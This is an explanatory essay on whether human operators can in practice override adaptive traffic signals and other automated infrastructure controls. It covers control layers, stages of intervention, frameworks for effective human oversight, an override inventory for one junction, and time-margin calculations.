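# Whether human operators can override automated traffic signals and infrastructure control in practice

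## What an override is and what makes it work

Automated controllers run much of the equipment that moves traffic, electricity, oil, gas and trains. At a road junction, a computer called the signal controller switches the lights from a roadside cabinet. In power grids and pipelines, operators monitor and command remote equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Almost all of these installations give people some way to take control. An override is any action by which a person stops, replaces or changes what an automated controller is doing. The operator is the person on duty who supervises the automation, in a control room or on site. An override can exist for years without anyone learning whether it would work when needed, as traffic signals show.

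### A queue on a side road

Suppose a main road crosses a side road at a junction where the city has installed adaptive signal control, software that continuously adjusts signal timings to measured traffic. In the evening peak, the software gives most of the green time to the main road. Twelve cars arrive on the side road in each two-minute signal cycle, but only nine get through, so the queue grows by three cars each cycle. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calls it a cycle failure when a green does not clear the waiting queue. Another signal stands 210 metres back along the side road. At seven metres per car, a single lane between the two junctions holds thirty cars, so the queue fills it in twenty minutes.

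Drivers at the junction behind then get a green light but cannot move because the road ahead is full. Researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute call this queue spillback, which wastes green time at the upstream junction. According to the National Institute for Congestion Reduction, this happens because the road between closely spaced junctions has no room for the vehicles that the green light releases.

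The figures in this case are illustrative, but field studies have found the same pattern. Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida*, measured eight corridors before and after adaptive control was installed. On average, queues shortened by about 16% on the major streets and grew by about 17% on the minor streets. Nearly as many vehicles got out of the side streets as before, so the effect on drivers there was mostly a longer wait. On 23rd Street in Panama City, travel times along the main road fell while the side streets "suffered significantly". Average travel time across the eight corridors fell by 9%, so the software was largely working as intended, but even then it can create a situation in which somebody ought to step in.

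A formal override is one that exists in the design, manual or contract, whether or not it would work when needed. Suppose the manual for the imagined system describes a command that guarantees the side road a longer green, and the vendor's contract provides for a return to fixed timings at any moment. Both are formal overrides. A working override is one that tests or real use have shown the people on duty can use in time and with the intended effect. If the only operator on shift is busy with a crash across town or has never used the command, or if the cabinet has lost its data link, the queue still reaches the junction behind despite the override in the manual.

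Pinellas County, Florida, had a mild version of this problem. Its operators could adjust RHODES, an adaptive system, only by editing text files, which they found difficult. Vendor support was also inconsistent, and the county stopped using the system.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as a button that halts a whole production line. Switching off adaptive control along an entire corridor to relieve one side road is a real but unattractive option, because it would work but might delay everyone on the main road.

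Sometimes an override is worth its drawbacks. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the city of Omaha, Nebraska, shut down adaptive control on Dodge Street during the evening peak because it performed so poorly in saturated traffic. That override worked, but it came out of a long evaluation, whereas the operator watching the side road in the example has twenty minutes. The adaptive system started in June 2019, the first evaluation ran to the end of September, and the vendor's retuned version went into operation in January 2020.

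### The layers between a person and a light

A command from a control room passes through several layers of equipment. The lowest layer is the field devices, such as lamps and vehicle detectors at a junction, circuit breakers in a substation, or valves on a pipeline. A local controller switches them. In a signal cabinet, the controller sits beside a conflict monitor, a separate device that forces the junction to flashing lights if it detects a dangerous combination of signals. Supervisory software, such as an adaptive system, coordinates many local controllers. The control room is the top layer. For roads, this is the traffic management centre, where a city or road agency watches and adjusts its signals.

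Products divide the work between these layers differently. In ACS-Lite, a low-cost adaptive system that FHWA funded, the local controller still runs every cycle itself. Every five to ten minutes, the supervisory software slightly adjusts each movement's share of green and the timing between neighbouring junctions, within minimum and maximum limits. RHODES has three levels within the software alone. One estimates slow changes in traffic across the network, one allocates green time to each movement, and one times each signal change using the predicted arrival of individual vehicles.

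An operator who wants a longer green for the side road therefore has to know which layer sets it. A change at the local controller may last only until the supervisory software sends its next correction, and a new limit in that software may not take effect until its next calculation.

Layers can also lose contact with each other. Pinellas County tried a second adaptive system, OPAC, and had a communication failure between the processor that ran it and the signal controller. An evaluation of OPAC in Virginia in the late 1990s found that it stayed effective when it lost its link to the central system. This is good for drivers but complicates an override, because the automation keeps running at the roadside while the control room may have lost its means of commanding it.

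An override also needs a usable fallback, the simpler mode that runs when automation is switched off or fails, such as a fixed timing plan or manual operation. Omaha had a good one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that adaptive control did worse than a well-timed corridor in most periods of normal traffic. Agencies that retime their signals usually do so only every three to five years, and a city with outdated timing plans gains much less by switching the adaptive software off.

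### Approving, supervising and taking over

Operators can hold authority over automation in different ways, and the difference lies mainly in what happens when they do nothing.

When a person must approve each action in advance, the automation stops if that person does nothing. A traffic engineer checking a new timing plan before it goes live is one example. This suits slow decisions, but nobody could approve every decision OPAC makes, because it repeatedly chooses whether to extend a green by one or two seconds or end it. Checking every output is hard even at a slower pace. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people twenty minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 test answers, which left less than fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

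Under supervision, the automation continues unless an operator intervenes. Adaptive signals generally run in this mode. *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb* (tportal, May 2026), a Croatian news report that draws on the BBC, describes an AI system in the Tees Valley in north-east England that predicts congestion and automatically adjusts 196 signal systems. The system is meant to give operators a tool to act before a queue forms. When no operator intervenes there, it may be because nothing is wrong or because nobody has looked.

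In a manual takeover, the operator chooses the signal changes, either from the control room or at the cabinet. This gives the most direct control but covers the fewest junctions, because an operator working one junction has little attention left for the other 195. The hardest moment is often the switch from supervising to taking over.

### Six stages of an intervention

The operator must notice the queue on the side road before they can relieve it. Sharma and colleagues cite FHWA's finding that citizen complaints typically drive changes to the 330,000 traffic signals in the United States, because agencies don't continuously measure performance. To check whether each approach gets fair access, FHWA suggests measuring queue length for each movement, and green time relative to how heavily traffic occupies the approach.

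Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads* (August 2026) describes about 170 AI-based adaptive signals whose cameras analyse queues up to 100 metres from the junction. The imagined queue would extend beyond that range after about ten minutes. Operators relying on these cameras alone might then be unable to tell a 110-metre queue from a 200-metre one.

The operator then has to diagnose the cause. A long queue can come from the software's priorities, a crash, a broken detector that registers no cars, or a blockage further down the road. More green time solves the problem if the software's priorities caused it, but not if the road ahead is blocked. Even a formal evaluation can give unclear results. Sharma and colleagues report in their abstract that adaptive control worsened side-street delay in most scenarios, but in their summary that delay fell at most junctions in peak periods after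 the retuning.

Next the operator must decide, which means weighing the side road against the main road and knowing whether the decision is theirs to make. They must then reach the control, which may be on another screen, behind another agency's log-in or in a cabinet across the city. They must send the command to the right junction and the right layer, in a form that no interlock blocks. Interlocks stop unsafe commands, including an operator's. Finally, they must wait for the effect. If the new green serves fourteen cars per cycle and twelve still arrive, a queue of thirty needs another half hour to clear.

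These stages run in series, so strength at one cannot make up for failure at another. An excellent control is useless to an operator who never noticed the queue, as is a correct diagnosis when the data link is dead. If an operator succeeds 95% of the time at each of the six stages, given success at the stage before, the whole intervention succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 90% per stage, the figure is 53%. Retrying improves the odds when there is time, but every stage and every retry takes minutes. An agency that tests an override by pressing the button on a quiet afternoon and watching the lights change has tested little more than the command and the delay before the lights respond.

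### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective at reducing risk only if the person overseeing the system meets all four of their conditions. They wrote about AI in high-risk uses, but their definitions also apply to a signal controller without machine learning.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. For example, an operator has it when they can lengthen the green light for a side road and the signals change accordingly. They can lose it under time pressure, such as when an option is open for only a split second.

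*Epistemic access* is sufficient, but not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation. For example, the operator can see the side-road queue, knows which command will shorten it, and has a fair idea of how that command will affect the main road.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. An operator may lack it near the end of a night shift spent watching forty screens on which nothing has happened. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They count that oversight as ineffective even though the person has done nothing unusual, and the remedy is to design the job better.

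*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to do what the role requires. Operators whose managers judge them on main-road travel times have a reason not to override the signals to help the side road. Operators may also have a reason not to if they must file a report after each override and doubt they could justify it.

On this account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility. So a city that names an operator as the safeguard but gives them no functioning control has assigned the blame without the means to avoid it. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. These results are self-reported and don't measure performance, but they suggest that taking away real options may also weaken an overseer's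 sense of understanding the situation.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. An agency can use their conditions to decide what to check, but it must set its own threshold.

### Separating the person from the control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by a larger group that includes some of the same researchers, rearranges this scheme. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, then monitor the result. For the intervention step, it considers the person and the action separately. *Oversight capability* covers the person's authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with others. *Intervention feasibility* covers whether the action is available, whether it addresses the risk at hand, and how much effort,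 money and time it takes.

An operator without permission to change the signals and an operator with a dead data link both lack causal power, but the first needs a new rule and the second needs a technician. The 2026 framework distinguishes these cases. It also covers the negative consequences of using an override, which matter when an override works reliably but no one dares to use it. However, it has no separate heading for self-control, so the older list is a better guide for night shifts and long quiet periods.

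The table sets both schemes against the six stages. The match is approximate, since neither group wrote with these stages in mind.

| Stage | A failure on the side road | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Heading in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The queue runs past the camera's range | Epistemic access, self-control | Monitoring |
| Diagnose | A broken detector makes a full road look empty | Epistemic access | Monitoring |
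| Decide | Managers reward main-road speed | Fitting intentions | Capability |
| Reach the control | The operator has no log-in | Causal power | Capability |
| Give the command | The data link is down | Causal power | Feasibility |
| Wait for the effect | The road fills before the longer green can help | Causal power | Feasibility |

Neither scheme comes from studies of signal operators. Gaube and colleagues tried theirs on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding that risk on paper is useful, but it does not show that the scheme helps overseers catch more failures.

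Much of this also applies to traffic signals that use machine learning. Queues grow in the same way and commands pass through the same layers, however the software sets its timings. Diagnosis is likely to differ. An operator can check a fixed plan against a printed table, but Gaube and colleagues point out that the signals people must interpret when they monitor AI are often probabilistic and may drift over time.

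### Three positions on what override is worth

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone steps in before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which includes decisions about whether to keep using a system. Omaha's evening shutdown was a systemic decision, as was the removal of adaptive control from Newberry Road in Gainesville, where it made traffic worse and was gone shortly after installation. Another view is that operators regularly rescue automated systems, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified errors that automation had made. Showing that they do so in real time would require records of operators who caught a failure during a shift and changed the outcome.

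The opposing view is that human override is mostly nominal. Its proponents point to people who rely too much on automated outputs and miss errors, and to others who trust automation too little and replace good decisions with worse ones. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for harm they lack the agency to prevent. Failures that nobody caught and attempted overrides that had no effect would support this view. Agencies seldom hear about a missed failure unless it leads to a complaint or a crash, so the available records probably make operators look more effective than they are.

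A third position is that some functions should not be open to override at all. The easiest example is the conflict monitor, which guards against showing green to two crossing streams of traffic, whether the command came from a person or a program. No one in a traffic management centre has a good reason to give that command. The case is harder to make for whole functions that run too fast for people to follow than for a narrow protection like this. Closing a function to operators prevents both their mistakes and their corrections, so the case for doing it depends on how often each occurs, and on how much damage the mistakes cause and the corrections prevent.

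## Listing what operators can change at a signal, a substation or a pipeline

Before a city decides which functions its operators should still be able to change, it needs a single table of the ones they can change now. This table is hard to compile from memory because the overrides at a single junction are in several places: behind a locked door on the cabinet, in the control room's software, on a vendor's web page and in the transmitters that fire crews carry.

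### One row for each command

Each command has its own row, even when several share a screen or a panel, because commands that look alike can depend on different equipment. A flash command from the control room goes through the data network and the signal controller, while the flash switch in the cabinet usually works without either.

Each row of the inventory records who may use the override and from where, what it can and cannot change, how to cancel it and what it depends on. The dependencies take the most work to find. A command to switch off adaptive control may need electricity at the cabinet, a data link and the agency's central server. If the vendor hosts the software, the command may also need the vendor's cloud service and a valid account there. Whoever compiles the inventory has to trace the command from the operator's screen to the signal lamp with the people who maintain each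 part.

Crossing out one dependency at a time in the finished table shows which overrides would remain if that dependency failed. If the data link fails, every control-room override fails with it, however many the table lists, and only the roadside controls are left. If mains power fails, a police officer has to direct traffic by hand once any backup battery runs down.

### Switches in the cabinet

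Many North American signal cabinets have a police panel behind a small separate door that police officers can open with their own key. The panel typically has a switch that turns the signal lamps off, another that selects normal or flashing operation, and often a third that selects automatic or manual control. In manual control, an officer presses a button to move the signals to the next step in their sequence. The button is sometimes on a cord so that the officer can stand where they can see the traffic.

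This is the most direct remedy for the queue on the side road, because the officer can leave that road on green until the queue has gone. But it needs an officer at the junction, and it breaks the timing with neighbouring signals that the officer may not be able to see. The button only steps through the sequence stored in the controller, so the officer cannot create a new combination of greens.

The flash switch usually sets the main road to flashing yellow and the side road to flashing red, or every approach to flashing red. A separate flasher drives the lamps, so the switch still works when the signal controller has failed. It cannot give the side road a green light, so drivers there must stop and wait for a gap.

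The Florida transport department's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2009, revised 2017) sets narrow conditions for routine flashing. It encourages flashing yellow and red where the main road carries fewer than 200 vehicles an hour. Above that, traffic must fall short of two of the standard tests that justify a signal, and the main road must carry more than four times as much traffic as the side road. The imagined side road has 360 cars an hour, so the main road would need more than 1,440, and drivers facing a flashing red would find few gaps. Flashing can keep a junction open when its signal is broken, but in this case it would make the queue worse.

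### Commands from the control room

FHWA publishes sample requirements that agencies can select from, edit and fill in when they buy signal software. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (2019) covers the software that a control room uses to run its signals. It is a draft final version and expressly not a standard, specification or regulation. FHWA intended it for relatively small projects that buy existing products. A companion, *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, came out of a project that FHWA sponsored from December 2010 to August 2012. These documents show what a buyer can ask for, but confirming what a city has requires checking its own contract and tests.

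The central-system samples include three manual commands that change how a junction runs: start a stored timing plan, set the junction to flash, or set it to free operation, in which it responds to its own detectors without coordinating with its neighbours. FHWA asks that a manually selected plan take priority over plans selected any other way. The software should prompt the operator to confirm each command, log it with the time, accept a start time, end time or duration, and return to the daily schedule when the command ends.

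A stored plan helps only if somebody has prepared the right one. If one car leaves the side-road queue every two seconds, the current nine cars per cycle need about 18 seconds of green, and fourteen need 28. The relief plan therefore has to take ten seconds from the main road in every two-minute cycle. If no such plan exists, the operator can only choose among plans written for other problems. According to FHWA's guidance, an operator who forces the system out of adaptive mode would typically use plans that staff had developed earlier, or adjust the signals by hand in response to what they see.

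The automatic return to the old timings can also undo the effect of an override. The relief plan needs half an hour to clear the queue of thirty cars, so a twenty-minute timer would leave ten waiting. Once the old timings return, the queue grows back to thirty in less than a quarter of an hour. The inventory should therefore record what the junction returns to as well as when. Without a timer, the risk is that the override may still be running the next morning.

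Operators may also want to change the length of a single green. A *hold* keeps the current green on, and a *force-off* ends it. Both are basic functions of a signal controller, and supervisory software can use them to control the junction. Whether control-room staff can issue them by hand depends on the product, and FHWA's sample list of manual commands does not include them.

Traffic signal operators can place a call, which simulates a waiting vehicle or pedestrian. This works well when a broken detector has left a side road without any green light. It does little for a queue that the detectors already register, because a call requests a green light but doesn't make it longer.

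For adaptive systems, FHWA's samples include a command that ends adaptive control for one group of signals and another that ends it everywhere. The samples also let users keep the software running within limits. Users can set a minimum and maximum length for each phase (the part of the cycle that serves a particular movement), limit the length of the whole cycle, cap how much a phase may change between cycles, and fix the order of phases at a chosen junction.

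A 28-second minimum for the side road would be the least disruptive remedy because the software would still manage everything else. But the minimum would apply whenever the side road's phase runs, even at three in the morning, unless someone removes it or ties it to a schedule.

Another sample requirement is for the software to start a chosen timing plan when it detects a queue at a chosen location. An engineer could set up the relief plan months in advance, using a detector 150 metres back on the side road, so the operator would not have to notice the queue. However, the plan would also start when the road ahead is blocked and more green time cannot help.

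### Calls from fire engines and railway crossings

Fire crews in many cities can trigger preemption, which interrupts the normal signal sequence to give their approach a green. This counts as an override even though nobody in the control room takes part. Transit priority is milder, and in FHWA's samples it starts a green earlier or ends it later while adaptive control continues.

At a junction beside a railway crossing, track equipment also requests preemption when it detects a train. The signals first give a green to any vehicles on the tracks, then stop traffic from heading towards the crossing. This is not an override, because no person requests it, but it can displace one. An operator who has just lengthened the side-road green may lose it when a train approaches, and should not be able to prevent that. The top priority that FHWA gives to a manually selected plan applies only over plans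 selected in other ways.

Agencies can choose what the neighbouring signals do when one junction in a group is preempted. FHWA offers one sample in which they stay in adaptive control and another in which selected signals switch to local control, then return to adaptive control when the preemption ends.

The central-system samples also let an operator send a simulated emergency-vehicle call. If the side road has a preemption channel, the call would quickly turn its signal green, but it would also interrupt every other movement, so few agencies would want to use it routinely to clear queues.

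### Limits that survive an override

Most overrides change which phase gets the green and for how long, but don't change the safety timings in the signal controller. Minimum greens prevent a light from changing back before drivers have had time to react. In common US controllers, a command to end the green (a force-off) has no effect until the minimum green, any Walk signal and the flashing Don't Walk that follows it have finished. FHWA also asks that adaptive software allow the use of timings that agency policy has set in the local controller.

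Clearance times are the yellow light and the short period after it when every approach is red. Operators normally cannot shorten them with the manual-advance button, because the controller ignores the button until they finish. In US practice, preemption may cut short a Walk signal or the flashing Don't Walk, but not the yellow or the red clearance.

Manual control at the cabinet needs the most careful checking. The officer typically decides how long the green lasts and, depending on the model, may also control the pedestrian timings. In that case, an officer who presses the button too soon could leave a slow walker in the middle of the road.

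Maximum greens limit software more reliably than people, since an officer or a hold command can keep a green on well past its usual maximum. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving learned controllers from simulation to real equipment, includes experiments with "shielding", a filter between a learned policy and the signals. According to the paper, shielding cannot avoid force-offs, because they fire when the maximum green elapses. The controller in the cabinet then ends the phase regardless of the software's output.

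The conflict monitor is the firmest limit on what operators can change. It checks the voltages that reach the lamps, so it catches wiring faults as well as bad commands. After it forces a junction to flash, a technician usually has to visit the cabinet to reset the monitor. Every control-room row in the inventory should therefore list under "cannot change" that no remote command restores a junction the conflict monitor has shut down.

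### Competing users, failures and fallback

Under FHWA's central-system samples, many users can watch a junction, but only one at a time can control its database, first come, first served. This lock ends after a set period of inactivity, and an administrator can take control away from a user with lesser rights. The inventory should list that administrator and their working hours, because the lock can otherwise keep out the only person who has noticed a queue of traffic.

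A lock in the central software does not stop a technician from changing timings or turning a switch at the cabinet. FHWA's solution is a function that compares the central database with the local controller's and highlights the differences. It finds altered timings, but a switch's position is not a timing value, so an operator may need a separate status display to see it.

In the samples, signals switch to a fallback when equipment fails, without waiting for an operator. If the data link to a chosen controller breaks, every controller in its group can return to local control, and the system sends an alarm. If the adaptive processor fails, the signals return to central control or to their own daily schedule, and the local controllers keep receiving data from their detectors. FHWA describes several fallbacks, including coordinating signals on a common cycle, letting each junction respond only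 to its own traffic, and having signals follow one critical junction.

Detector failures are harder to interpret. The software may substitute data from another detector or the failed detector's own history. It would then set the side road's green time for a typical evening while a longer queue waited undetected. The fallback keeps the junction running, but an operator has to know that the screen is showing substituted data rather than measurements.

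Fallback and override can also conflict. If the data link fails after an operator has started the relief plan remotely, the junction might keep the plan until its timer runs out or switch immediately to the daily schedule. FHWA's samples require a return to local control but leave the agency to specify the details, so it is worth settling in the contract which of these happens and recording it in the "how it is cancelled" column.

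### When the controller is learned

Some newer signal software uses reinforcement learning. A program tries many actions, usually in a traffic simulator, and learns a rule, called a policy, that picks the next signal action based on current traffic and scores well on a measure such as delay. In many designs, the policy is a neural network with thousands of numerical weights.

When the software uses reinforcement learning, an operator can still start a stored plan or switch the software off, because neither command depends on how the software reached its decisions. The agency can also restrict the software's outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a simulated controller chooses only how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds, with the phase order and clearance times fixed. Raising the side road's minimum green to 28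 seconds would help with the imagined queue there just as it would in a conventional adaptive system.

Operators cannot readily correct the policy. If a fixed plan gives the side road too little green, an engineer can find the number in a table and change it, but a neural network has no such entry. The developer must change the measure the policy learns from, or the traffic it learns on, and then train it again. The new policy may behave differently at hours and junctions where nobody had complained. Even a new output limit should be tested in simulation first, because in this design the limits applied during training and the policy was not trained under any others.

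One response is to replace the neural network with rules that people can read. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) distils neural controllers into short programs that may be easier to inspect, maintain and adapt. *SignalClaw* (2026) uses a large language model to evolve readable signal rules and logs how each one developed. Staff could then diagnose a fault, patch the rule and recertify it, with manual override built into the architecture.

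These are reasonable designs, but the evidence for them comes from simulators. *SignalClaw*'s experiments used a single network of sixteen junctions, with every event reported perfectly and no sensor noise. Engineers can edit a readable rule later, but that is little use to an operator who has twenty minutes to act.

Other designs do not give the learned component direct control of the lights. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a language model diagnoses congestion and recommends settings, but every final action must pass through explicit signal constraints. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of systems built on models that handle several kinds of data, concludes that fallback and rollback should stay with verified controllers and accountable operators until controlled operational evidence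 supports giving such agents more authority.

An operator deciding whether to switch off a learned controller also needs to know how the fallback would perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that studies mostly compare learned controllers with fixed timings, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. Actuated control uses detectors to extend or end each green light. A city with an actuated fallback may lose much less by switching off the learned controller than the published gains suggest.

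There is little public documentation of how operators override a learned controller on a live street. The Tees Valley and Israel have AI-based traffic signals, but press reports cannot replace an operating manual, so buyers should have the vendor fill in the inventory rows before they sign a contract.

A deployment in electricity is better documented, although the tool only gives advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter service in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of possible actions instead of a single recommendation. Operators override it by choosing something else, so its entry in an inventory would mostly cover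 what they can do without it. According to the paper, engineers without such a tool explore remedies by hand, using simulations and their own experience. This fallback works only while they have the time and skill to use it.

### A breaker, a valve and a pump

The same columns can be used for other infrastructure. A circuit breaker in a substation disconnects a power line. A control-room operator can open or close it through SCADA, and a technician can do the same at the breaker's own panel, where a local/remote switch determines which of them has control.

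Operators can usually open a substation's circuit breaker, but they often cannot close it. After a serious fault, a lockout relay may block closing until someone resets it, often on site. Another relay blocks closing if the two sides of the breaker are out of step electrically. Operators can usually switch off automatic reclosing, for example while a crew works near the line, but the protection relays can still open the breaker when operators want it closed. The controls run on a substation battery so that they keep working during a grid outage.

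On a pipeline, the control room can close a valve that has a motor or another powered actuator, and a crew can often move the same valve with a handwheel. Closing it isolates a section of pipe but does not empty it, so a leak can continue until the pressure falls or the section drains. In a liquid line, closing a valve against the flow also raises the pressure upstream, so operators may have to stop the pumps first. Remote control depends on power and communications, and the inventory should record whether the valve opens, closes or stays where it is when either fails. Many valves have no actuator, so someone has to drive out to operate them by hand.

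A pump often has a three-position switch marked hand, off and auto. In auto, a level sensor or a program starts and stops the pump. In hand, the pump runs regardless of the program, and in off it stays stopped. The switch works without a data link, but it also overrides commands from the control room, so operators there typically cannot start a pump left in off.

The wiring determines which protections still work when a pump is switched to hand. The motor's overload protection normally does, but the cut-out that stops the pump when the tank is empty may not, and the pump can then run dry. The switch stays in hand until someone returns it to auto.

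### An inventory for one junction

The table fills in the inventory for the imagined junction. It assumes that the city runs its own central server and the vendor hosts the adaptive software in the cloud. If the cloud service fails, the city loses the commands that switch off adaptive control or change its limits, but it can still send the relief plan from its own server. That helps only if the signal controller gives the plan precedence over any adaptive settings it still holds. The city should check whether it does before an outage. No action in the table can shorten a yellow light or clear a conflict-monitor fault.

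| Override | Who and from where | What it changes | What it cannot change | How it is cancelled | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual-advance button | Police officer at the cabinet | Length of each green | Order of phases; neighbouring signals | Switch back to automatic | Cabinet power, signal controller, key |
| Cabinet flash switch | Police officer or technician at the cabinet | All signals go to flashing | Cannot give the side road a green | Switch back to normal | Cabinet power, flasher, key |
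| Stored relief plan | Operator in the control room | Side-road green rises from 18 to 28 seconds | Preemption; a blockage further down the road | Timer or operator; returns to the daily schedule | Cabinet power, signal controller, data link, city server, a plan prepared in advance |
| Free operation | Operator in the control room | Junction responds to its own detectors | Maximum greens; coordination is lost | Timer or operator; returns to the daily schedule | As for the relief plan, plus working detectors |
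| Simulated side-road call | Operator in the control room | Requests a side-road green | Length of that green | Operator removes it, or it clears once served | Cabinet power, signal controller, data link, city server |
| Hold or force-off | Technician at the cabinet | Extends or ends one green | A force-off cannot cut the minimum green | Technician releases it | Cabinet power, signal controller, laptop and log-in |
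| Adaptive control off | Operator, through the vendor's website | Whole corridor returns to stored plans | Quality of those plans | Operator switches it back on | Cabinet power, signal controller, data link, vendor's cloud and account |
| Side-road minimum of 28 seconds | Signal engineer, through the vendor's website | Shortest green the software may choose | The software's other priorities | Engineer restores the old value | As for switching adaptive control off |
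| Emergency preemption | Fire crew in their vehicle | Gives their approach a green | Red clearance; a railway request that ranks higher | Ends when the vehicle has passed | Cabinet power, signal controller, transmitter and receiver |

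## Comparing the time available with the time operators need

The inventory lists an operator's commands but doesn't show whether any of them would take effect soon enough. On the imagined side road, the queue takes twenty minutes to reach the junction behind, but on a shorter, busier road it might take four, with the same operator and commands.

The time margin is the time before harm becomes unavoidable minus the time an intervention takes. An intervention passes through six stages, so the calculation is:

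*Time margin = time available − (notice + diagnose + decide + reach the control + give the command + wait for the effect)*

If operators need more time than they have, the harm occurs before they can intervene, however well the control itself works. Both times must be measured from the same moment, which here is when the trouble begins, such as when a queue starts to grow, not when somebody notices it.

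### A lane that fills in four minutes

Suppose a lane between two junctions stores 20 vehicles. At peak times, 700 vehicles an hour arrive and the signal lets 400 through. The queue grows by 300 vehicles an hour, or five a minute, and fills the lane in four minutes.

An operator watching camera pictures takes three minutes to notice the problem. Working out the cause and deciding what to do takes another minute, and finding the right screen and sending the command takes one more. The new timing then takes up to one signal cycle, or two minutes, to take effect. If it takes the full cycle, seven minutes have passed in total, and the lane has been full for three of them.

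The city then installs an automatic queue alarm and prepares a relief plan in advance.

| Stage | Operator watching cameras | Queue alarm and prepared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 min | 30 s |
| Diagnose and decide | 1 min | 30 s |
| Reach the control and give the command | 1 min | 20 s |
| Wait for the effect | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 7 min | 3 min 20 s |
| Margin | −3 min | +40 s |

Most of the improvement comes from the alarm, which saves two and a half minutes. The signal cycle now takes up more than half of the total, and training won't shorten it. On the earlier side road, even the slow operator would have had a margin of thirteen minutes, so a city has to calculate the margin for each approach and can't declare an override adequate for its whole network.

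The relief plan must also give the lane enough green time. About 23 vehicles arrive in each cycle and 13 leave. At two seconds per vehicle, as on the side road, the lane needs about 47 seconds of green instead of 27. A smaller increase would slow the queue's growth without stopping it.

A small increase in traffic can eliminate the 40-second margin. If arrivals rise from 700 to 760 an hour, the queue grows by six vehicles a minute and fills the lane in 3 minutes 20 seconds, exactly the time the operator needs. The four-minute estimate also relies on average flow, but vehicles leave only on green. If the queue starts from nothing just as the light turns red, the lane first fills after about 2 minutes 50 seconds, so an engineer who works from hourly averages can easily overestimate the time available.

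### Where the numbers come from

Traffic counts and the length of the lane give the time available. The counts should come from an evening with heavy traffic, since that is when operators will need the override.

Noticing is the hardest stage to time. A control room's log usually starts when an alarm sounds or an operator types something, so someone has to find the true start of the event from another source. Tyler, Simpson and Hoose (2016), in *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring*, reviewed more than 1,700 hours of camera footage to check how many stopped vehicles a motorway radar had detected. A city could use video on a smaller scale, comparing the time a few queues began to form with the time of the first log entry for each.

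The log is more useful for timing diagnosis and decision, because it can show when an alarm appeared and when the operator classified it or sent a command. An agency that installs a learned controller should time diagnosis again. The time to reach a control includes time spent logging in, phoning another agency or driving to a cabinet. The signal controller's records show when the new timing started, and detectors show when the queue stopped growing.

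Adding up the average time for each stage gives the average total, but an override that is fast enough on average may still be too late on many evenings. The stages also affect each other. An operator who is busy with a crash will probably be slow to notice the queue, diagnose it and send the command. Timing whole interventions, for example in drills, captures this.

### How nuclear plants credit a manual action

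The nuclear industry has a formal method for deciding whether a plant may rely on operators to take manual action. After a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and open a valve by hand, for example because the fire has damaged its cables. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives the commission's staff guidance on judging plans that rely on such actions, but it does not bind the plants.

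The commission defines the available time as the period from the first cue for an action to the adverse consequences of not taking it. It divides the time operators need into diagnosis time and implementation time, which includes collecting tools and procedures, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking that it responded. The available time starts later here than in the signal example, but the operator watching cameras would still be three minutes short, with one minute left after noticing the queue and four minutes needed.

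An action is *feasible* if the operators can complete it within the available time. It is *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions and with a high success rate. The commission gives the example of a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three, which makes the action feasible but not necessarily reliable.

To show that an action is feasible, the plant calculates the time available, estimates the time needed and confirms the estimate in a demonstration. At least one established crew, chosen at random, carries out the action with the normal minimum staffing. The plant may not choose only from the crews with the most recent training or lay the tools out beforehand. If a valve's handwheel tends to be stiff, it should be stiff in the demonstration too. Staff who would normally be at the far end of the site start from there.

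Even a careful demonstration is easier than responding to a real fire, when smoke, noise, a locked door or a faulty radio could slow the crew down. Crews also differ in strength, experience and response to pressure. For an action to count as reliable, the plant has to show that there is extra time to absorb these delays. It can add time for each source of delay or start from an already pessimistic estimate.

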